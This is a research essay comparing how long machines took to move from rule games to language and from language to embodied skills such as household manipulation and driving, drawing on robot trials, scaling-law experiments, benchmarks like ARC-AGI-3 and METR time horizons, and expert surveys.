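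Freeway driving was the first part of driving that machines could demonstrate, but in late 2026 Waymo can't offer it. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company began driverless freeway service in California in November 2025, paused it in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed in July. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 on 5 November, and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic the next day. The state banned the cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere.

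Neither incident injured anyone, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. But CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that elsewhere Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses, entered flooded streets and shut down during a power cut. Keeping in lane at a steady speed was already possible in 1987, and most of the work since then has gone into situations that a car meets once in thousands of miles.

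### What robots do unaided

In 2010 a robot at Berkeley folded 50 out of 50 towels that it had never seen before, taking about 25 minutes per towel. This is the only dated result for household manipulation. Robots have since become much faster and more versatile, but the other three cells for household manipulation are still empty.

In the broadest independent assessment, *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded the best robots on 14 tasks in February, though they had to rely partly on manufacturers' videos and figures. All three navigation tasks had reached at least pilot use in the real world, but none of the six household tasks had. According to Rivière and Denain, this is because navigation tolerates small errors much better than grasping does.

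Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom came closest, and robots had done both in the lab and in some unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. At 95%, a robot would fold ten T-shirts in a row without a mistake only about 60% of the time, if failures are independent. DYNA Robotics did better with uniform items. Its machine folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed inspection. Cooking was furthest away. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and the most capable cooking system used ingredients that people had already peeled and cut.

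Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, published results from a harder test in September 2026. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded and put away towels, and made beds in 30 homes where they had never trained. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have not been independently peer reviewed. Even if they are accurate, the robots fall well short of an ordinary adult, who very rarely fails to finish making a bed.

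1X already takes orders for a humanoid home robot, the $20,000 NEO, but that is not enough reason to fill in the last cell. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account of the robot, explains that early owners will get a machine that does only basic chores by itself. For anything unfamiliar, they can book a 1X employee to steer it remotely through a virtual-reality headset. In one of the first press trials, a person controlled every movement, and NEO still took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment.

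About five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, but the large majority follow a script or a human operator. The best examples of robots that handle objects autonomously are in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan picks up items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and it calls a person when it gets stuck. Robots of this kind work in spaces designed around them, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that they succeed more than 99% of the time.

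Humanoid robots in factories do narrower work than their appearance suggests. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, one of Figure's robots loaded over 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. That is one part every 50 seconds, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, and the robot performed the same operation throughout. In a Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings, about a dozen humanoids have handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. They take 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, while a skilled worker takes about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. At a 98% success rate, they would fail on 1,200 parts in roughly 1,000 hours of running, or a little more than once an hour.

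City News Service expects Chinese shipments of humanoids to rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. But shipments are a poor measure of use, since most of the machines are still in labs and showrooms, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). The difficulty is much the same as it was with cars. A robot that does a task once is far easier to build than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years, as Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* points out.

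### Training computation at each stage

Deep Blue has no figure in the last column because it did its computing during play. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a three-minute move. A neural network is trained once and then used in every later game, but Deep Blue started its search again on each move, so its total depends on how many games IBM chose to play. Engineers and grandmasters supplied much of its chess knowledge, and their work doesn't appear in any FLOP count. Its chips also evaluated positions with purpose-built circuits, and converting those evaluations into arithmetic operations would be guesswork.

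Computation during training can replace some of the computation during play. In their match, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Adding the two kinds of computation together, or comparing one program's training with another's search, would hide this tradeoff.

Each of the 5,000 chips in AlphaZero's nine-hour chess run could do 92 trillion operations a second. The run therefore used at most 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the true figure is lower because chips rarely run at full speed. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games, used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in training.

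The estimates for language models and robots come from Epoch AI and run to mid-2025. The largest is 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is about 24 times the figure for GPT-4 and 1,600 times the figure for GPT-3. The leading models for robot manipulation typically use about 1% as much computing power as frontier models in other fields. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which tidies bedrooms, took 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5 took 5.8 × 10^23.

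Even these figures overstate the computing used to train AI for robotics specifically, because Epoch counts all the training of any network that affects a robot's actions, including language and image models that others had already trained. The largest amount it found for robotics alone was about 10^23 FLOP. But Epoch leaves out the computing used to run simulators, and it couldn't estimate some important systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics.

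### The two gaps in years and in FLOP

The dates give the following gaps. Chess stands for games throughout.

| Milestone | Embodied task | Games to language | Language to embodied task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First working program | Household manipulation | 9 years | 44 years | 4.9 |
| First working program | Driving | 9 years | 21 years | 2.3 |
| Near an ordinary adult | Household manipulation | 56 years | more than 3 years | more than 0.05 |
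| Near an ordinary adult | Driving | 56 years | about 0 years | about 0 |
| Routine use | Household manipulation | 45 years | more than 4 years | more than 0.09 |
| Routine use | Driving | 45 years | 2 years | 0.04 |

When each stage is dated by its first working program, the gap between language and embodied experience is several times as long as the gap between rule games and language. When each stage is dated by when machines matched ordinary adults, the second gap began only recently. It disappears if driving is the embodied task, because self-driving cars and chatbots reached that level at about the same time. Using Go instead of chess shortens the first gap at that level from 56 years to about 33.

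Popular accounts usually apply different standards to games and language. They start from a victory over the best player in the world and end with a chatbot that converses about as well as an ordinary person. The gap to GPT-4 is 7 years from AlphaGo's win and 26 years from Deep Blue's. A forecaster who expected the next gap to be the same length would add it to 2023 and predict competent household robots in 2030 or 2049. Starting from Mac Hack would at least apply the same standard to both tasks, and it would move the prediction to 2079.

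The FLOP figures also vary with the systems compared. GPT-4 used about 130 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, or 2.1 orders of magnitude more, and at least 1,400 times as much as AlphaZero's chess run. But GPT-3 used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. In other comparisons, the game program used more than the language model. GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs in early 2019, used 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Later that year, AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the video game StarCraft II, used 58 times as much.

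Nobody can calculate the second gap in FLOP, because no robot has crossed it yet. Suppose that a robot as good as an ordinary adult at housework would take 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4 was the first machine to master language, the second gap is 0.7 orders of magnitude, about a third of the first. If it was GPT-3, the second gap is 2.5 orders of magnitude, about nine times the first. Raising the invented figure to 10^28 makes the second gap 1.3 times the first with GPT-4 and 16 times with GPT-3. The ratio therefore changes more with the choice between GPT-3 and GPT-4, released less than three years apart, than with a hundredfold change in the robot figure.

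### Whether resources closed the first gap

The four-step argument also claims that computing power, data and money got machines from games to language. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known case for a similar view. Drawing on seventy years of research, he argues that general methods that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in what researchers know about a problem. Built-in knowledge helps at first and is satisfying to work on, but progress with it levels off. In chess, search beat attempts to imitate human understanding, and he describes similar outcomes in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

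Similar examples have begun to appear in robotics. Figure says in *Introducing Helix 02* that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written control code with a single neural network. The network learned whole-body movement from over 1,000 hours of human motion and from practice in simulation.

Sutton makes a good case that general methods win once computers are fast enough. This doesn't mean that the methods available at a given time will succeed with more computation, because someone still has to invent a general method. All his examples are problems on which machines had already succeeded, so they can't show how often researchers had plenty of computing power and still failed.

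The 2012 advance in computer vision comes closest to the stronger claim. AlexNet, the network responsible, named the objects in photographs with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry in the same competition. A program counted as right if any of its five guesses was correct. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes that the ideas behind AlexNet largely dated from the 1980s. Its developers trained it for five or six days on two graphics chips made for video games, using about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. A Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of 1988, would have needed almost six years at its maximum speed for the same computation.

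So a researcher in 1988 could have had roughly the right method but no practical way to find out. Besides running on faster chips, the network learned from 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs, a collection that didn't exist in the 1980s. But labelled photographs, like chips, are a resource that money can buy.

Language, by contrast, needed a new network design as well as more computing power. If computing power had been the main obstacle, good language models should have appeared as soon as somebody could afford the training. In 2017, DeepMind could already pay for about half of GPT-3's computation, the amount it used for AlphaGo Zero. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, only appeared in the middle of that year. Earlier language networks mostly processed text one word after another, which left the parallel circuits of a graphics chip idle much of the time. A transformer processes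 all the words of a training passage at once, so extra chips helped language far more than they would have without it.

Another method turned models that continue a text into models that answer questions. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 models on people's judgements of which answers were better. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

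A defender of the resources view can reply that money paid for the people who invented these methods, and that the transformer spread because it made good use of more computation, as Sutton would predict. This reply has some merit, since GPT-4 took about 11,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, and OpenAI could not have got from one to the other by ingenuity alone. The most natural reading is that new methods made the progress possible and resources then produced most of it. Whether robotics already has its equivalent of the transformer therefore matters a great deal for the next gap.

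A lack of computing power does not seem to be holding robots back. QT-Opt, a grasping system that Google trained in 2018, took 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, so GR00T-N1.5 used about 40,000 times as much seven years later. That is a much larger increase than the one from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, although most of it probably came from pretraining on language and images. Still, no robot can yet clean a kitchen from start to finish. Epoch AI observes that many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that train far larger models for other purposes, so they could use more computing power if they knew how. It identifies scarce data and perhaps hardware as the constraints, and suggests that robots could improve quickly once those ease, because the computing power is already available.

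Better language models do not automatically help either. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) explains that the small language and vision models robots use to understand commands and recognise objects are already good enough. Language models may help more directly, however. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm, though it was not designed to control one.

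For now, developers are spending heavily on data. Figure found that vendors couldn't supply enough variety, so instead of buying the usual collections it gathers video of people doing everyday tasks through its own app. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, users upload 30 minutes of video every second, or 1,800 years of video per year. At that rate it would take about 55 years to collect the 100,000 years in Goldberg's data gap, and video without motion commands is less useful for training a robot than the recordings he has in mind. But the video evidently helps. In the 30 unfamiliar homes, Figure's model completed 56% of its tasks, while a version trained without the video completed 9%.

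## Controlled experiments on what more data and computing buy

We can't tell from history how much of AI's progress came from computing power, because data, methods and budgets all changed at once. Researchers can instead hold the method fixed, train the same kind of system with different amounts of data or computation, and measure how its errors shrink. They have done this for board games, text and simple household tasks.

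### The price of halving an error

The results often fit a scaling law in which error falls with a power of the resources used:

error = k × R^(−α)

Here R is the amount of a resource such as FLOP or training examples, k is a constant that depends on the task, and the exponent α determines how fast the error falls. Halving the error requires multiplying R by 2^(1/α), which is about 10 if α is 0.3 and about 1,000 if α is 0.1.

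Suppose a $1 million training run produces a system that fails at 20% of its tasks, and customers will accept at most 5%. The developer has to halve the failure rate twice. With an exponent of 0.3, this takes a run costing about $100 million, which a large company can afford. With an exponent of 0.1, it takes a run costing about $1 trillion. A forecaster could therefore be right that more resources would close the gap and still be wrong about the price by a factor of 10,000. Even mistaking an exponent of 0.12 for 0.1 would raise the estimate from about $100 billion to about $1 trillion.

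### Hex boards of different sizes

A board game lets an experimenter vary the difficulty of the task as well as the resources. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this with Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Snapshots of these networks then played about 700 million matches against each other. The strongest snapshots also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards this small.

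Jones measured strength in Elo, the chess rating system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Each tenfold increase in training computation raised the best networks by about 500 points, until they played perfectly. A program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two games in three. Each row and column added to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board took about 118,000 times as much as a 3×3 board.

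The gaps between Hex board sizes are equal when measured by the factor increase in computation, which is the same from 4×4 to 5×5 as from 8×8 to 9×9. Something like the disputed claim that the gaps between stages are comparable is therefore true of Hex. But Jones had seven board sizes, all for one game, to establish the pattern, while the three-stage argument has only one closed gap to extrapolate from. Curves fitted only to the smaller boards predicted results on the larger ones well, and the predictions improved quickly with each size added.

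Jones also found that networks played no better than chance below a certain amount of training computation, and that this minimum rose about fourfold with each increase in board size. Someone who trained only small networks on a large board would have seen no benefit from extra computation and might have abandoned a method that works.

Jones warned that such smooth curves might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. They seem slightly more general, since *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar curves for Connect Four and Pentago. But all three are rule games, so computation can still generate the data.

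### Predicting text

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models ranging in size from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 1.5 billion. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. Loss fell as a power of computation, with an exponent of about 0.05. Taken literally, this means that halving the loss requires about a million (2^20) times as much computation.

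Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens and fitted a different formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can always guess a writer's next word. By this formula, their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, has a loss of about 1.94. That is as uncertain as choosing among seven equally likely tokens, compared with five or six for a perfect model.

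Under this formula, no amount of computing could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, because the loss can't fall below 1.69. Halving only the part above 1.69 takes about 90 times as much computation, if the developer divides it well between a larger model and more text. So two careful experiments on the same task lead to very different estimates of the extra computation needed to halve "the error", a factor of a million in one and 90 in the other, mainly because their definitions of error differ.

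According to the 2020 study, a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size that had taken about as much computation to train. The earlier curves had fitted their own data well, but they led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text used to train them.

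Developers no longer follow the 2022 Chinchilla recipe closely. It gets the lowest loss from a given amount of training computation, but a popular model can cost more to run than to train, so training a smaller model for longer is often cheaper overall. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while the smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models in 2024 trained on about 1,900.

A bigger change is that developers now have other ways to spend computation. Since 2024 they have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, so results also depend on how much computation goes into each answer. This has mattered a lot for some abilities. Years of falling loss had not been enough to make models good at ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Models without such reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026, while Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, according to The Decoder's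 *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Loss is still used to measure progress. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that it could help people understand progress. Perplexity expresses loss as the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among. For Chinchilla, it was about seven.

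### Teaching robots by demonstration

The closest equivalent for physical tasks is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes. It passed peer review for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers recorded people doing tasks with a hand-held gripper and trained robots to imitate them. In one task, the robot picks up a bottle, pours water into a mug and puts the bottle on a red coaster. In another, it places a computer mouse facing forward on a mouse pad.

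For the main comparison, they collected up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 settings, using a different object in each. They trained separate controllers on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of these pairs of setting and object, with all or some of the demonstrations, and tested each controller in eight new settings with new objects. Other versions varied only the objects or only the settings. In all, they collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 robot trials.

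Adding new settings and objects helped robots far more than adding demonstrations of the same ones. The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number of settings and objects. With 32 combinations of setting and object, progress levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 for each. Robots adapted more easily to new objects than to new rooms. After training with eight objects in one room, they scored above 0.8 out of 1 on objects they had never handled.

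The researchers then tested training with 50 demonstrations in each of 32 settings. With unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar settings, robots succeeded in 85% of pouring trials and 92.5% of trials with the mouse. On two new tasks, they succeeded in 87.5% of trials at folding towels and 90% at unplugging a charger. Four people had collected the data for both new tasks in one afternoon.

Going further also looks feasible. The fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 with the mouse would take 1,191 settings. Since robots scored 0.93 with 32 settings, this implies an exponent of about 0.5, so halving the shortfall takes roughly four times as many settings. The same four people, working at that afternoon's pace, could visit 1,191 settings in about a month if they could find enough desks. Doing this for a thousand tasks would take 300 people about a year.

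That calculation extends a curve based on six points to 37 times its range, and assumes that a thousand household tasks are all as easy as moving a mouse. The robots' performance also depended heavily on earlier training on images. When the researchers trained the vision network from scratch, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Enlarging the vision network helped considerably, but enlarging the network that generates movements did not. Each controller learned only one task. The researchers left open whether a robot could do a task nobody had demonstrated, and thought studying this would require data from thousands of tasks.

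### Larger datasets, human video and practice

Physical Intelligence reported a similar experiment with π0.5, its bedroom-tidying model, in a peer-reviewed paper at the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning. The company varied the number of locations in its mobile robots' training data from 3 to 104 and tested the robots in unfamiliar homes. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. But about 98% of the examples in the first phase of training came from sources other than these mobile robots, including different kinds of robot and the web.

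The largest datasets belong to companies, and the claims about them are harder to check. In November 2025 the startup Generalist AI announced that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of real manipulation, or about 31 years, compared with one year in the largest robot dataset Goldberg had counted. It reported that the model's error in predicting movements fell as a power law as the amount of data grew. The announcement was not peer reviewed, and a robot may not do tasks better just because its model has lower prediction error. The Tsinghua researchers found that a similar measure often did not match how well their robots performed.

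Training on video of people appears to help robots, as it did in Figure's test in unfamiliar homes, though the evidence again comes mostly from companies. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that such video helped its robots only once the model had trained on enough varied robot data. If that is right, an experiment with a small robot dataset would have shown no benefit from the video, much as a small network playing Hex on a large board gains nothing from more training.

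Robots can also improve through their own trials. In 2018, Google's QT-Opt learned to grasp from 580,000 attempts by real robots and picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley published a much faster method in *Science Robotics* in 2025. A person first gives the robot some demonstrations and briefly takes over when it goes wrong, while a trained classifier detects success from camera images and provides the reward. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice on each task, robots succeeded almost every time at jobs such as fitting a memory module into a computer. Robots trained only to imitate a comparable amount of human data succeeded about half as often.

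Physical Intelligence applied practice to a general-purpose model, π*0.6, in November 2025:

1. The robot attempts a task, and a person sometimes corrects it by remote control.
2. A second network learns to estimate how close each moment is to success.
3. Training labels each action as better or worse than that network expected.
4. The robot learns from both kinds of action, and the developers then instruct it to produce the better kind.

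The company says this more than doubled the rate at which its robots completed the hardest tasks and cut failures by about half. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. The company made these measurements itself, but they are consistent with the Berkeley result, and both are evidence against the view that physical practice must take millions of attempts. In both experiments, people supplied demonstrations and corrections, and the robots practised particular tasks. Neither experiment measured how the benefit grows over a wide range of amounts of practice, so we can't tell from them how much more practice it would take to halve the remaining errors.

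### Comparing the exponents

One could try to compare the stages by putting their prices side by side:

| Experiment | What halves | Resource | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | Odds of losing to a given opponent | Training computation | Just under 2 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, text | Total loss | Training computation | About 1 million times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, text | Loss above the estimated minimum | Training computation | About 90 times |
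| Tsinghua researchers, mouse task | Shortfall from a perfect score | Settings, each with a new object | About 4 times |

The table's rows can't be compared directly, because they measure different things. Halving the odds of losing at Hex, halving the uncertainty about a word and halving the points lost while moving a mouse are not equal amounts of progress, and nobody has a way to convert one into another. The resources also differ, since a new room can't be converted into a number of FLOP. Comparing the rows anyway would suggest that physical skill takes far fewer resources to improve than language, which is implausible given that chatbots are in everyday use and household robots are not.

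The exponents also don't measure where each curve starts or how low the error has to go. Language models became useful while their loss was still well above the minimum, because there are many acceptable ways to write a sentence. A robot that drops one glass in twenty is probably unacceptable in a kitchen, even if its error rate falls quickly with more data or computing.

A curve may not continue outside the range in which it was measured. The Hex curves are flat below the threshold and flat again at perfect play, so a straight line fitted to the middle would be wrong at both ends. The Tsinghua researchers suspected that some error would remain however much data they collected, but they had too few data points to estimate it. If their robots could never score above 0.98 with the mouse, for example, they would not reach 0.99 with 1,191 settings or any larger number.

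### Learning unfamiliar games by acting

Unlike these experiments, ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar task by acting, though without a body. It consists of 135 small turn-based environments that resemble video games and come with no instructions. A player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all the environments, while every leading model scored below 1%.

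The score for a level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1. An agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%, and one that finishes every level using twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. At launch, the human action count came from the second-best of ten first-time players, a fairly demanding standard.

| Date in 2026 | Best reported model | Score |
|---|---|---|
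| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| March, as rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100%, test setup not stated |

The scores rose unevenly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 5's result in July was almost four times the previous record of 7.8%, held by GPT-5.6 Sol. The November figure comes from TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), which reports that ARC Prize confirmed it.

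Part of the improvement came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. In July OpenAI ran the same model with two settings enabled, one that kept its reasoning and one that summarised older material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* says the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, nearly five times as high. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports only a tripling, so the two comparisons may not cover the same games. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

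ARC Prize now publishes two scores, each from a different harness. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves reasoning that the testers can't see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. If GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% with the Provider Adapter, it improved on GPT-6 Astra by only 0.1 percentage points.

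With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten, but the result is still striking because ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people.

On the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. The cost of the whole test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000, probably because Astra wasted fewer moves.

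Astra learned these games roughly the way Silver and Sutton proposed for an experiential agent. It wrote down where objects were and how they interacted, then planned from these notes. In a separate setup that let it write programs, it built a model of a maze with moving guards and checked the model's predictions against what happened.

It is less certain how far this ability carries over to other tasks. Opus 5 was developed after the format became public, and The Decoder points out that Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Likewise, despite its perfect score, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra on a coding index that TecStudio cites, and users complained that it repeated steps during long tasks.

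ARC-AGI-3 results can't be used to estimate an exponent, because the models differ in much more than computation. But they are good evidence that learning by acting is not what makes the third stage hard for machines. The benchmark's environments are deterministic and closed-ended, so they resemble rule games with the rules hidden. A wrong move uses up one action and breaks nothing. Someone learning to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen also has to discover hidden rules, but can't assume that the same action will have the same effect every time.

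### Human time as a common unit

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tries to put different kinds of task on one scale by how long they take a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from existing test results in several fields.

In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through menus to change a setting, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

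These results show two kinds of gap. A fiftyfold difference is about 5.6 doublings, so if horizons in both fields double every four months, computer use stays roughly two years behind. Driving would fall further behind every year, because a hundredfold increase in horizon takes eleven years at one doubling every twenty months, but a little over two years at one every four.

The driving estimate is by far the weakest. METR took the average distance a Tesla drives before the driver has to take over from a website that collects reports and app data from Tesla owners. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. Drivers may also switch the system on mainly where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but lacked comparable data, so the 20 months may reflect one company's approach more than the difficulty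 of driving.

The computer-use estimate has its own problems. For one of the two tests behind it, METR had only overall scores, so it had to assume that longer tasks become harder at the same rate as in its own software tests. That test's creators found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they examined, and better clicking might quickly close much of the gap. METR also expects benchmarks in general to be easier than real work, because tasks that are cheap to run and score are easy to train on.

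A person's time is a useful unit only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. METR found this to be broadly true of programming but not of video, where the length of a clip is a poor guide to how hard questions about it are to answer. Even where the unit works, results vary widely. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* notes that the best systems at the time scored just over 40% on computer tasks that take people about two minutes, while AI could quickly find information in texts that would take people days to read. METR cites a suggestion that chess programs plausibly have horizons of years. On its later page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

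METR's treatment of driving can be extended to housework. If a robot folds 95% of T-shirts correctly and its failures are independent, it has an even chance of folding about 13 in a row without a mistake. If a person takes 30 seconds to fold a shirt, the robot's time horizon is about seven minutes. Cutting the failure rate to 1% would raise the horizon to about 35 minutes, even if the robot still couldn't fold a fitted sheet.

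## Expert surveys and forecasts

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked thousands of AI researchers when machines will be able to do particular tasks. The tasks come from all three stages, so subtracting one predicted date from another gives a predicted gap in years. Some of the dates have passed, so one can check how well the researchers judged the order and spacing of those tasks.

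### Predictions from 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey. In May and June 2016, the team contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. Each respondent considered a few milestones chosen at random from a list of 32, so some milestones had only about two dozen answers. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do the task, while others estimated the chance within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

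| Milestone | Predicted date (50% chance) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Roughly met in 2019 |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee | 2022 | Not shown |
| Translating as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | Met by about 2023 |
| Assembling any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Not shown |
| Writing a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Met by about 2023 |
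| Beating the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | Not shown |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Apparently met in 2025 |

The researchers forecast progress in games and language well. They predicted that AI would reach the poker and translation milestones about four years apart, which is roughly what happened if Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals in 2019, counts as good enough to win the World Series of Poker.

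Respondents forecast physical skill poorly. They expected robots to fold laundry two years before machines could translate and four years before machines could write a school essay. Chatbots now do both, and the laundry milestone is more than four years overdue. Robots fold some garments fairly reliably, but nobody has shown one that can fold whatever a clothes shop sells as fast as an employee. The gap between language and this embodied skill therefore runs in the opposite direction to the one respondents predicted. One plausible reason for the error is that a robot had already folded towels in 2010, when no program could write a passable essay, which made laundry seem closer to being solved.

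The largest error was in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student scored 90. If that is right, the milestone came 25 years earlier than respondents had forecast, though they had expected it to come 28 years after laundry folding.

AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol less than two months before the survey opened, but the survey still included a Go milestone because Grace and her colleagues were asking whether a program could win at that level with a human amount of practice, perhaps 50,000 games instead of many millions. AI has not completed even the rule-game stage by that standard.

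The respondents were machine learning researchers. Roboticists might have been more cautious about when machines could do laundry, but there is no direct evidence of this. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh in which roboticists expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2065, and other AI experts expected this by 2061. A matching calculation from Grace and colleagues' own data gave 2057. However, Walsh's question didn't separate physical tasks from the rest.

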